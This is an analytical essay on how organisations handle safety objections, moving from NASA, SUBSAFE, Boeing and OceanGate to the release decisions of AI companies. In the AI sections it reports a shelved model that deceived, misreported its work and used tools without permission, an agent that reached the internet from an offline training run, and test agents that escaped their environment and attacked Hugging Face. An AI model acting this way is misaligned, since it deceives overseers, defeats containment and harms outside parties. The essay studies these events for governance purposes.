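The Columbia board pointed to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, as a success. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank on a deep test dive in April 1963, killing everyone aboard. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, SUBSAFE is meant to keep the sea out of the hull and make sure a crew can recover if water gets in. The first criteria, issued that December, covered design, materials, construction, testing and record keeping.

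According to NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), the Navy granted few waivers from these rules, and an organisation separate from the programme's managers checked that each submarine complied. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who oversaw ship design and engineering, told Congress that his office controlled the technical requirements. NASA's report is dated six weeks before Columbia broke up, so some people at the agency already knew how an independent authority worked.

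| Period | Submarines lost outside combat | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1915–1944 | 13 | One every 2.3 years |
| 1945–April 1963 | 3, including Thresher | One every 6 years |
| Since April 1963 | 1 | One in 63 years |

The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE. Its only loss since 1963 was Scorpion, in 1968, which it had not certified. If losses had continued at the 1945–1963 rate, the Navy would have lost about ten submarines by now.

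The Navy applied SUBSAFE across its fleet, so there was no similar group of submarines without it for comparison. Losses had already become much rarer before the programme began, and five of the early losses happened while the country was at war.

The numbers are also small. If the true rate had not changed since 1945, the chance of at least three of the four losses falling in the first 18 years would be about 4%. But the Navy created SUBSAFE because of Thresher, so counting that loss in the "before" period exaggerates the improvement. Without it, the chance rises to about 13%. Scorpion doesn't help the comparison much either. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs SUBSAFE, says the cause of its sinking is unknown, so nobody can tell whether certification would have saved it.

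Some more direct evidence comes from the submarine San Francisco, which hit an undersea mountain in 2005 and got home badly damaged. Officials quoted in The Day's *'Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen again'* (2013) said SUBSAFE had been critical to its return. They had an interest in the programme, but a hull surviving a collision is the kind of result it was designed to produce. SUBSAFE probably made submarines safer, but the loss record can't show how much of that came from engineers refusing to give way to managers and how much from better welds and testing.

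Success in preventing accidents can also make people complacent. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, told WHRO (2023) that people who have never seen an accident in their careers find it hard to believe one can still happen.

### How NASA handled dissent over Starliner

A formal dissent channel is meant mainly to keep objections from being filtered out before they reach senior officials. Someone who disagrees with a decision puts the objection on record, and it goes up to officials who have to address it. NASA says that for a crewed flight, staff present formal dissents and leaders reconcile them at the agency-level flight readiness review.

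A flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule tested the arrangement in 2024. The capsule launched on 5 June with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a planned stay of about eight days at the International Space Station. Five thrusters cut out on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. The crew recovered four of them and docked. Boeing soon became convinced that Starliner could bring the crew home, but NASA's engineers could not agree.

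In an informal poll reported by SpaceNews that August, some members of the programme's board said yes, some no, and others thought more data might persuade them. Nobody had yet filed a formal dissent, because the board had not made a recommendation to dissent from. On 24 August the final review unanimously chose to return Starliner empty, according to Payload's *NASA Finally Chooses Dragon for Starliner Crew Return*, and Nelson, the NASA administrator, approved the decision. Starliner landed in September. Wilmore and Williams came back the following March in a Dragon capsule built by Boeing's competitor SpaceX.

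The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) praised how NASA made the decision. The panel, which Congress set up in 1968 to advise NASA, said the Technical Authorities had "an appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof of safety instead of making dissenters prove danger. It added that a crew module thruster had also failed during the descent, "confirming the wisdom of the decision".

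That last argument is close to outcome bias. NASA had worried about a different set of thrusters, in another part of the spacecraft. The decision was reasonable because nobody could say how likely those thrusters were to fail, and it would have been just as reasonable if every thruster had worked on the descent.

The dissenters also had unusually favourable conditions. The station could house the astronauts for months, another capsule was available, and Starliner had met the main aims that needed a crew by the time it docked. The case is therefore weak evidence that the same process would work when waiting meant abandoning a mission.

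### What NASA's investigators heard

In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team to investigate the flight. Its findings, published a year later, are much less flattering. The team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Some felt that the burden was on NASA to show the spacecraft was unsafe instead of on Boeing to show it was safe, the same reversal that Boisjoly complained of in 1986. One compared opposing the programme's view to "pushing a rock uphill". Another called the mission management meetings "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in".

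*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces a passage on how the Technical Authorities and other NASA offices felt that the programme undervalued or ignored what they said. According to the passage, it took "governance intervention" to make sure that engineers analysed more data before the final decision. This is the best evidence from the case for independent authority, because the formal structure still produced the analysis when persuasion was failing.

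The panel and the investigators disagree about how much say the Technical Authorities had, perhaps partly because they drew on different evidence. The panel observed readiness reviews and talked to leaders, while the investigators interviewed the people who had been arguing. The investigators also reported that relations improved later in the mission, after Boeing changed some of its team. The interviews are the better source on whether dissenters felt heard, though people may have remembered the arguments as worse once they knew how serious the faults were.

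The interviews also show that some people kept quiet because they thought objecting was useless, rather than out of fear. The panel had seen no evidence of retaliation at NASA and thought it exceedingly unlikely, yet one interviewee recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." People who feel this way need some sign that an objection could change the decision, which job protection doesn't provide.

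The Technical Authorities did not prevent Starliner's crewed launch either. Thrusters had failed on both of its earlier uncrewed flights, and the investigators found that NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving whether the thrusters would overheat. The safety panel could not work out how NASA came to waive a requirement for backup thrusters in the crew module, apparently without the data to justify it. A thruster in that module failed during the descent, which left no further backup on one axis of control, and losing one more would have killed any crew aboard.

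NASA (2024) had described its process for deciding on the crew's return as free of "schedule pressure or compressed timelines". That may have been true in August, but in the five years before the launch, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, because it kept moving the date a little at a time. The investigators also blamed NASA's wish for two companies that could carry crews, which made it more willing to accept risk.

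SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman, who had become NASA administrator in December 2025, called the agency's decision-making and leadership more troubling than the hardware. He was criticising NASA under his predecessor and had flown twice on the rival Dragon capsule, but the team had finished its work before he took office.

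He also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, which requires an independent review. The safety panel had argued that if NASA had done this just after the docking, everyone would have known much sooner who would decide about the crew's return. The root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown when NASA published the investigators' report, according to Michigan Public. In June 2026, NASA and Boeing were still working through the issues the report raised, and the next flight, which would be uncrewed, might be up to a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

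### Certification by someone outside the company

A regulator that can refuse a certificate can stop managers of any rank from overruling a safety objection, provided that the law requires the certificate and the regulator learns of the problem. During the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing's authorized representatives, who checked designs on the FAA's behalf, knew of warnings about MCAS that the agency never received.

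Congress tried to repair this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. As the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation describes it, the act changed certification in several ways:

- The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and assign its own safety advisors to work with them.
- It may not delegate work on a safety-critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.
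- Manufacturers must run formal systems for finding and managing safety risks.
- A changed version of an existing aircraft must have a safety analysis that considers the changes together.

The second of these addresses the assumption that pilots would react to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. But the committee's Democratic staff reported in late 2021 that the FAA had missed several deadlines, including one for reviewing whether it had enough engineers.

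Delegation also leaves a conflict of interest, which approving the individuals who do the delegated work doesn't remove. Richard Kucera, a former GE Aviation engineer, told the committee's staff that he had to check engines on the FAA's behalf while preparing the same engines to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed".

The act also set up an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024 the panel reported a disconnect between senior managers and other staff, some of whom doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorized representatives, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that pay and furloughs could still be used to retaliate. In 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing, partly for interfering with safety officials, which suggests that the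 doubts were justified.

The FAA required an improved angle-of-attack sensor before it certified the MAX 10, which shows that an outside certifier can still get a design changed. Airliner crashes are so rare that it would take years of accident data to show whether the reforms have made new aircraft safer.

### Stopping work, speaking out and going to prison

*Stop-work authority* lets anyone on a site halt a job they think is dangerous, which in principle prevents a supervisor's override within minutes. The Deepwater Horizon's crew had this authority but didn't use it because they didn't recognise the danger. At Upper Big Branch, a foreman did stop mining to fix the air supply, and he says a vice president suspended him for it. The right to stop does little for people who can't interpret the warning or who expect to lose pay for acting on it. These two cases don't show how often such stops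 prevent accidents, because a job stopped in time doesn't lead to an inquiry.

Whistleblower protection addresses suppression by making it illegal to punish people who report a danger. The 2020 act, passed after 346 people had died in the two 737 MAX crashes, extended federal protection to the employees, contractors and suppliers of aircraft manufacturers. The Senate committee credits five of the seven whistleblowers who agreed to be named, including Boeing's Ewbank and Pierson, with helping to shape the law.

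Legal protection can also be too slow, as it was for Lochridge, who dropped his federal complaint after OceanGate sued him. Someone in his position needs help with legal costs while the case is open, and an official who receives the complaint and can inspect the vessel. An anonymous hotline may also not help, since miners at Upper Big Branch didn't use theirs to report conditions underground.

*Personal criminal liability* is meant to deter executives from overriding safety objections, but the cases offer little evidence that it does. Blankenship received only a year in prison, and the senior managers at BP and Boeing faced no charges over their decisions. An executive who studied this record would conclude that he was unlikely to go to prison.

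The threat of prosecution may also make it harder to learn from a disaster. Eighteen Massey officials and the two BP supervisors declined to answer investigators' questions.

### What the remedies cost

Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 20% of unsafe launches and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. If two such reviewers must both approve a launch, and their errors are independent, they let through only 4% of unsafe launches but block 19% of safe ones. Five reviewers let through almost no unsafe launches but block 41% of safe ones.

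Reviewers' errors are rarely independent, because reviewers tend to read the same briefing. Suppose that in 15% of unsafe launches the crucial fact is missing from that briefing, so every reviewer misses it. Adding a second reviewer then reduces the share of unsafe launches approved only from 20% to about 15%, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 15%. Each added reviewer will still block safe launches at the same rate as before. This is a good reason to fix filtering first. A veto over the Challenger launch would not have helped NASA's top officials if nobody had told them about the O-rings.

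Delay is the most visible drawback. DeLoach accepted that hearing everyone out meant NASA would sometimes "not move very fast", and the argument about Starliner lasted about eleven weeks. Even so, technical teams told the investigators that they hadn't had enough time to evaluate the data. The management team published no agenda, so people felt they had to attend every meeting in case the crew's return was decided there.

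Extra reviewers can also blur responsibility. During the Starliner mission, a Boeing-led management team assessed the data, and then a NASA-led board asked for more. The safety panel found the relationship between the two groups ambiguous and feared that decisions about risk could unintentionally pass to contractors. The Columbia board had made a similar complaint about the many signatures at NASA's readiness reviews. Requiring the consent of one named person avoids some of this confusion but relies heavily on that person.

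Independent safety review also costs money. If a project pays for its own safety reviewers, its manager can cut their hours instead of answering their objections. Central funding prevents this but doesn't protect reviewers from budget pressure on the whole agency. NASA listed technical authority, along with staffing and budgets, among the challenges that the safety panel raised in its 2025 report. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports the panel's warning that cuts would shrink NASA's staff to its smallest since 1960 and that the agency was losing technical oversight.

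### Which remedies bind a chief executive?

Most of these remedies were designed for organisations where someone above the project manager can settle a dispute. They work differently when the person who wants to proceed runs the organisation.

| Remedy | Mainly addresses | Whom it binds | How a chief executive could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent technical authority | Override | Project and programme managers | Replace the official or cut the office's budget |
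| Formal dissent | Filtering | Managers who might keep an objection to themselves | Hear the dissent and go ahead |
| Outside certification | Override | The whole company, where the law requires a certificate | Withhold information, or operate where nobody requires one |
| Stop-work authority | Override on site | Supervisors | Punish those who use it |
| Whistleblower protection | Suppression | Everyone, but only in how they treat the objector | Sue, or wait for the objector to run out of money |
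| Criminal liability | Override and concealment | Everyone, after the event | Leave no evidence of what he knew |

At NASA, a programme manager can't settle a disagreement with a Technical Authority alone, but the administrator can. Nelson said before the Starliner review that the final decision would be his. Isaacman heard Camarda's objections to the Artemis II heat shield and went ahead with the flight. The process ensured that both men heard the dissent, but it couldn't stop them from overruling it.

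Outside certification comes closest to binding a chief executive in advance, because he can't dismiss the regulator. For the same reason, he may try to avoid needing a certificate, as Rush did when he gave up classification and stopped trying to register Titan in the Bahamas.

An internal veto can stop a chief executive for a while. By his own account, OceanGate's first director of engineering blocked the 2019 expedition by refusing to approve the cracked hull, and lost his job for it. For a veto to last longer, the chief executive would have to have no control over the appointment, pay or budget of the person who holds it.

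## What has happened to safety objections inside AI companies?

At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the chief executive or someone he designates has the final say on whether a new AI model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, the chief executive shares that decision with one other officer. Each company publishes a *safety framework* that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such framework and 11 other companies have since followed. Evidence of how companies treat objections in practice is much scarcer and comes mostly from company statements, leaks and people who resigned.

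### Who decides under the published rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends whether to release a model. The chief executive, or the person he designates, appoints the group's members, can reject their advice and can decide without them. The board can reverse his decision. OpenAI records the group's advice and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The company also promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but no rule specifically requires it to disclose when the chief executive has rejected the group's advice. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

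Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in July 2026, specialists draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, then make the "ultimate determination". The procedure has no rule for what happens if they disagree. They must send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the directors. At least 200 employees see the full report, and the public gets a redacted version.

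Anthropic's policy requires board and trustee approval of a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. It gives the board and trustees no explicit power to reverse other decisions, though a board can normally replace a chief executive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post by thezvi based on the papers Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

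Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, committees such as the AGI Safety Council approve the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous capability. Google makes such a model generally available only after the responsible committee accepts a written safety case. A September 2025 revision extended this review to some large internal uses. The February text doesn't say whether a chief executive can overturn a committee's decision, or what record the company must keep of a disagreement.

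### Complaints at OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush their tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. They had about a week to do the tests. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

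This is good evidence of production pressure, but weaker evidence of an override. The staff objected to the schedule, and nobody is known to have found a specific danger in the model that managers then ignored. OpenAI's own assessment, published that August, rated the model's overall risk as medium, and the company's rules at the time allowed it to release models with that rating. A rushed test can still give the right answer, but the people running it can't know in advance that it will.

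OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on automated tests before each release, partly because the company now releases models more often. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower studies by experts if it wants more evidence. Automated tests may relieve the pressure on testers, but only if the group feels free to ask for a delay.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on controlling much more powerful future systems, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike described years of disagreement over priorities, but he didn't identify a specific decision that Altman made against his advice.

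Other former employees had a financial reason to keep quiet. That May, Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the terms. Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

In an earlier case, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times about this in 2024, and Microsoft first denied it but later confirmed it. The board had not reviewed the model, so it had no objection on record for Microsoft to override.

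### OpenAI's halts in 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in the company's framework. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

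The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level, and the 2025 text specifies none. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached that level, which was more cautious than waiting for proof, but it paused only some of the work. By early September, it had confirmed that the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, was Critical and had released it. Whether OpenAI followed its rule therefore depends on whether it had specified adequate safeguards by then.

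The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The finding supports the concern about the model but doesn't show what OpenAI's safety staff had advised.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company acting on its safety staff's concerns. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan because researchers raised concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed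 the same day that it would not release the model.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had fallen short in tests of whether it did what people intended. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. The model had improved in one respect, being less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and making sure it did not exceed its authority.

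Jain's account comes from the company, though she runs the work whose results she described. The researchers who raised the concerns have not given a separate account, and no outside body has confirmed the test results. The UK institute's findings were about the earlier model.

Dropping a launch only weeks beforehand is costly, so the decision is better evidence of restraint than a promise in a policy document. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back. Customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, and the company could face lawsuits if it released one. A model that customers liked but safety staff thought dangerous would be a harder test of the company's restraint.

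OpenAI imposed a further halt in late September, after an AI agent reached the internet from a training run that should have been offline. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had taken more precautions. Because it was responding to an incident that had already happened, the halt is little evidence of how it treats employees who object beforehand.

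### Anthropic's pause pledge and its research threshold

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

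The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay highly capable models in some situations. For example, if it has a clear lead over every competitor, it must delay them until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can also choose to pause at any other time. Under the old rule, a chief executive who wanted to continue without adequate safeguards would have had to break the policy or get it changed, but the current policy may allow it.

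It is unclear whether Anthropic's safety staff opposed the change, so there is no basis for calling it an override. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to it and the board must approve them, so the chief executive cannot rewrite it alone.

One threshold in Anthropic's new rules concerns AI that roughly doubles the rate of progress in AI research. In a filing on 2 November 2026, Anthropic warned that it might be close to this threshold. Eight days later it said the threshold should be treated as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), which relays a report by Gizmodo.

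METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, independently found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. That supports part of Anthropic's statement, but not necessarily the claim about the rate doubling. The accounts do not explain who asked for the new wording or whether staff had argued for it earlier.

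If Anthropic reaches the threshold, it has to delay only in the situations its policy lists. It also has to meet stricter requirements for outside review if it leaves important information out of its public risk report. OpenAI's corresponding rule is stricter on paper, since the company must halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI defines its Critical level differently, as a model's ability to do AI research better than any human scientist or to sustain progress at about five times the 2024 rate for several months.

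Jacob Coxon, a researcher who spent three years at OpenAI and then a few months at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He told AFP that Anthropic should refuse to let AI systems build their own successors (*'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, The Standard, 2026).

In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned of "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), and acknowledged that AI systems designing their successors without supervision would be unsafe. The dispute is over whether human supervision would make Anthropic's work safe enough. The company said in October that it would write a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development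 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Coxon left before all his Anthropic shares had vested, which makes his concern more credible. He still held shares in OpenAI, and did not promise to give their value to AI safety groups until people had ridiculed him for keeping them. He had worked on training models rather than on safety decisions, and his published remarks do not describe a specific objection that a manager rejected.

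### What outsiders can't establish

None of these episodes is a documented override. The table sets out what is known about each decision.

| Decision | Did it follow the safety staff's advice? | Did the chief executive decide? | What outsiders confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches GPT-4o after about a week of testing, 2024 | Some staff objected to the pace; the group's formal advice is unknown | Company leaders set the date; Altman's part is unclear | Nothing about the dispute; reporters relied on insiders |
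| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | The UK institute found worrying behaviour in simulations |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Apparently yes | Unknown; the framework leaves it to Altman or his designee | No independent test results |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Unknown | His part is unclear | The published policies show the change |
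| Anthropic treats its AI research threshold as reached, November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | METR found that AI was speeding up its research |

The lack of a documented override is weak evidence that none has happened, because companies have more reason to announce restraint than overrides. Suppose a company heeds ten serious objections and overrides ten. If it announces eight of those it heeded, and staff reveal two of those it overrode, the public sees four cases of restraint for every override. Leaks can also make overrides seem more common than they are, since a reporter is more likely to hear from an employee who lost an argument than from one who won.

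Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but outsiders had only its word for this. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work, which may have been sensible.

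No standing body investigates decisions at AI companies the way the NTSB investigates crashes. Courts, regulators and Congress can demand evidence, but none of them routinely reconstructs how a company decided to release a model. Outsiders therefore can't compare what safety staff advised with what the chief executive heard, or learn which objections people withdrew before anyone wrote them down.

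Reviews that companies arrange themselves fill part of this gap. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound. Outside experts who review its risk reports may publish their disagreements, and the trustees must approve the choice of reviewers. But Anthropic requires these expert reviews only in certain cases or when the trustees ask for one. OpenAI may seek independent opinions for its Safety Advisory Group, but its framework does not require them. Neither policy gives a reviewer the power to question the chief executive under oath.

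## Should an AI company's chief executive have the last word on safety?

A chief executive with *final authority* has the power to make the binding decision after hearing all the advice. This includes stopping a release that everyone else supports and going ahead with one that the company's safety specialists still oppose. Few people object to the power to stop a release, but people disagree about whether a chief executive should be able to go ahead despite an unresolved objection, as OpenAI's published rules allow.

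### The case for the chief executive

When several people must approve a risky decision, each can later say that he relied on the others. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies name one owner for every important decision before anyone acts on it, and record any warning the owner overrides. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

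A chief executive can be responsible for a release without being the only person who must approve it. A safety officer could sign a statement that the risk is below the company's published limit, and the chief executive could sign another that the release is worth that risk. Each would then be accountable for their own statement. Holding people accountable afterwards is also a weak safeguard when the possible harm is far greater than any penalty.

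A chief executive can act faster than a committee. When an agent escapes from a training run, as one did at OpenAI in September 2026, the company shouldn't have to call a board meeting before it acts. Such an emergency is a reason to let the chief executive stop work alone, but approving a new model is rarely so urgent. The main exception is a repair to a model already in use, for which a company could write a quicker procedure.

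The chief executive also sees more of what is at stake, such as the customers who depend on the product and whether delay would help a more careless rival. If colleagues blame a safety officer for disasters but never for delays, the officer has reason to refuse too often. The chief executive's wider view helps in judging how much risk is worth taking, but not in deciding whether a test shows that a model can break into a hospital's computers.

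A chief executive without the last word may also treat safety as someone else's job. A former spacecraft test engineer argues in *Reflections on safety*, an essay comparing AI development with Challenger, that a good safety culture "must start at the top". An executive who expects a safety officer to catch every mistake may push staff harder.

Challenger is the best historical argument for letting top officials decide, but it supports a duty to send objections up to them more than it supports giving them more authority. The Presidential Commission thought that fully informed officials would probably not have launched. Those officials already had the power to stop the launch, but they lacked the information.

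### The case against

At OceanGate and Massey, the chief executive already had the information. Rush, who ran OceanGate, said in a video from about 2021, "I have broken some rules to make this", and claimed to have done so with "logic and good engineering behind me" (Fortune (2023)). *OceanGate CEO called certifying agencies for submersibles ‘over-the-top’* (Mollman (2023)) reports that he also dismissed those agencies as "over-the-top in their rules and regulations". *I don’t want to be a tattletale* (Taylor (2023)) describes an email exchange between former employees, one of whom was "so worried he kills himself and others". They had nobody inside the company to take their fears to, because Rush was in charge.

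Blankenship received daily reports of violations. He and Rush also controlled the budgets and could remove people who objected, so whoever created the pressure also decided whether it had gone too far. Unlike a project manager, whose superiors may correct him, a mistaken chief executive repeats his mistake in every decision that reaches him.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from earlier disasters, points out that "being permitted to raise a concern is not the same as avoiding the outcome". In their view, the outcome depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive, instead of arguing the matter afresh each time. Rush heard Lochridge's case, but no rule barred an uninspected hull from diving.

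Two disasters can't show how often giving a chief executive the last word does harm, and AI companies attract far more outside attention than OceanGate did. Even so, the two cases are a good argument against relying on a chief executive's character. In September 2026 Altman said, "The world should trust we are going to do the right thing", and gave as his reason that people at the companies felt the magnitude of what they were doing (Financial Express' *Trust us*). He may well be sincere, but Rush seems to have been sincere too, and his submersible's hull still failed.

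### Does AI development repeat the old patterns?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI companies with NASA before Challenger, Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes, and the operators of Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979. They conclude that AI companies face the same pressures more acutely, but accept that their cases "establish how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". They simplify the history by writing that people in all three cases raised concerns through the proper channels and lost, since several warnings about MCAS at Boeing never reached a senior manager.

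Like the Challenger engineers, AI testers often have ambiguous data and a deadline. OpenAI's staff had about a week to test GPT-4o. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum post, claims that outside evaluators typically get only days with a new model and proposes a minimum of sixty working days.

More time to check a model doesn't guarantee that engineers will understand what they find. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI engineers had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They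 admit that the length of a check doesn't show how good it was. But doubts accumulate if a company starts its next model before settling what the last check found.

#### Who has to prove what

Barkett and colleagues say that the burden of proof in AI has shifted onto those who urge caution, as it did at NASA. They support this mostly with general work on competition rather than records of release decisions, and some published rules place the burden on those who want to proceed. Under a "cannot rule out" threshold, a company must treat a model as possibly dangerous until tests show otherwise. OpenAI used the phrase "cannot rule out" about Astra when it tightened its controls in August 2026.

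The rule's effect depends on what it triggers. At G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, it triggers only more thorough testing, according to the company's framework as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Under the same framework, G42 presumes that a model is below the danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant public tests than another organisation's model that evaluators have definitively placed below that threshold. This may save work, but it assumes that the tests measure the dangerous abilities.

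The company also has to say how much evidence it needs to rule out a danger. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task, the calculation used for the shuttle's 24 launches rules out only success rates above about 14%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts, but someone who used it to try the task 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

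If the company sets the acceptable rate after seeing the results, it can pass almost any model. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, where an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank. Its risk department responded by changing the assumptions behind the test. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank.

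#### Past success, lost warnings and dependent safety staff

Some AI developers take past success as evidence of safety. Willison, who writes about software, quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger's warning that companies treat unpredictable AI outputs "as if they were reliable, predictable, and safe". A billion uneventful uses of a model are good evidence that it rarely causes a disaster in that kind of use. They are much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, just as the shuttle's earlier flights were little evidence that a colder launch would be safe. Barkett and colleagues sensibly propose requiring new evidence for each generation.

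There is less evidence that objections fail to reach top leadership. Barkett and colleagues cite the safety researchers who have left AI companies in protest, but Leike, one of the best known, was a senior leader who complained that OpenAI's leadership had different priorities. The traffic that OpenAI's engineers saw in May is a closer parallel, because it was a warning sign that the company did not understand for two months. But nobody is known to have raised it as an objection that a manager then held back.

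Safety staff at AI companies depend on the people they check. This is the clearest parallel with disasters such as Challenger, because the companies' own rules show it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or his designee appoints the group that advises him on risk. Kroll and colleagues describe a safety review without veto power as typical of AI development. They also cite experiments in which appointing someone to argue the other side had little effect when colleagues could tell that the dissent wasn't genuine. An official critic may do little good if everyone knows that the chief executive can ignore the criticism.

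Outside evaluators have a similar weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give some of them the same access as employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI company that had said who outside the company had the power to stop anything.

### Where the comparison may mislead

Several writers distrust historical analogies for AI, mainly the comparison with nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that thinking of AI in nuclear terms inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accepts that AI lacks the central control, physical constraints and distinct catastrophic events associated with nuclear weapons, but defends comparing it with nuclear power stations. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds partial lessons in the regulation of finance, medicines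 and aviation, but no complete template.

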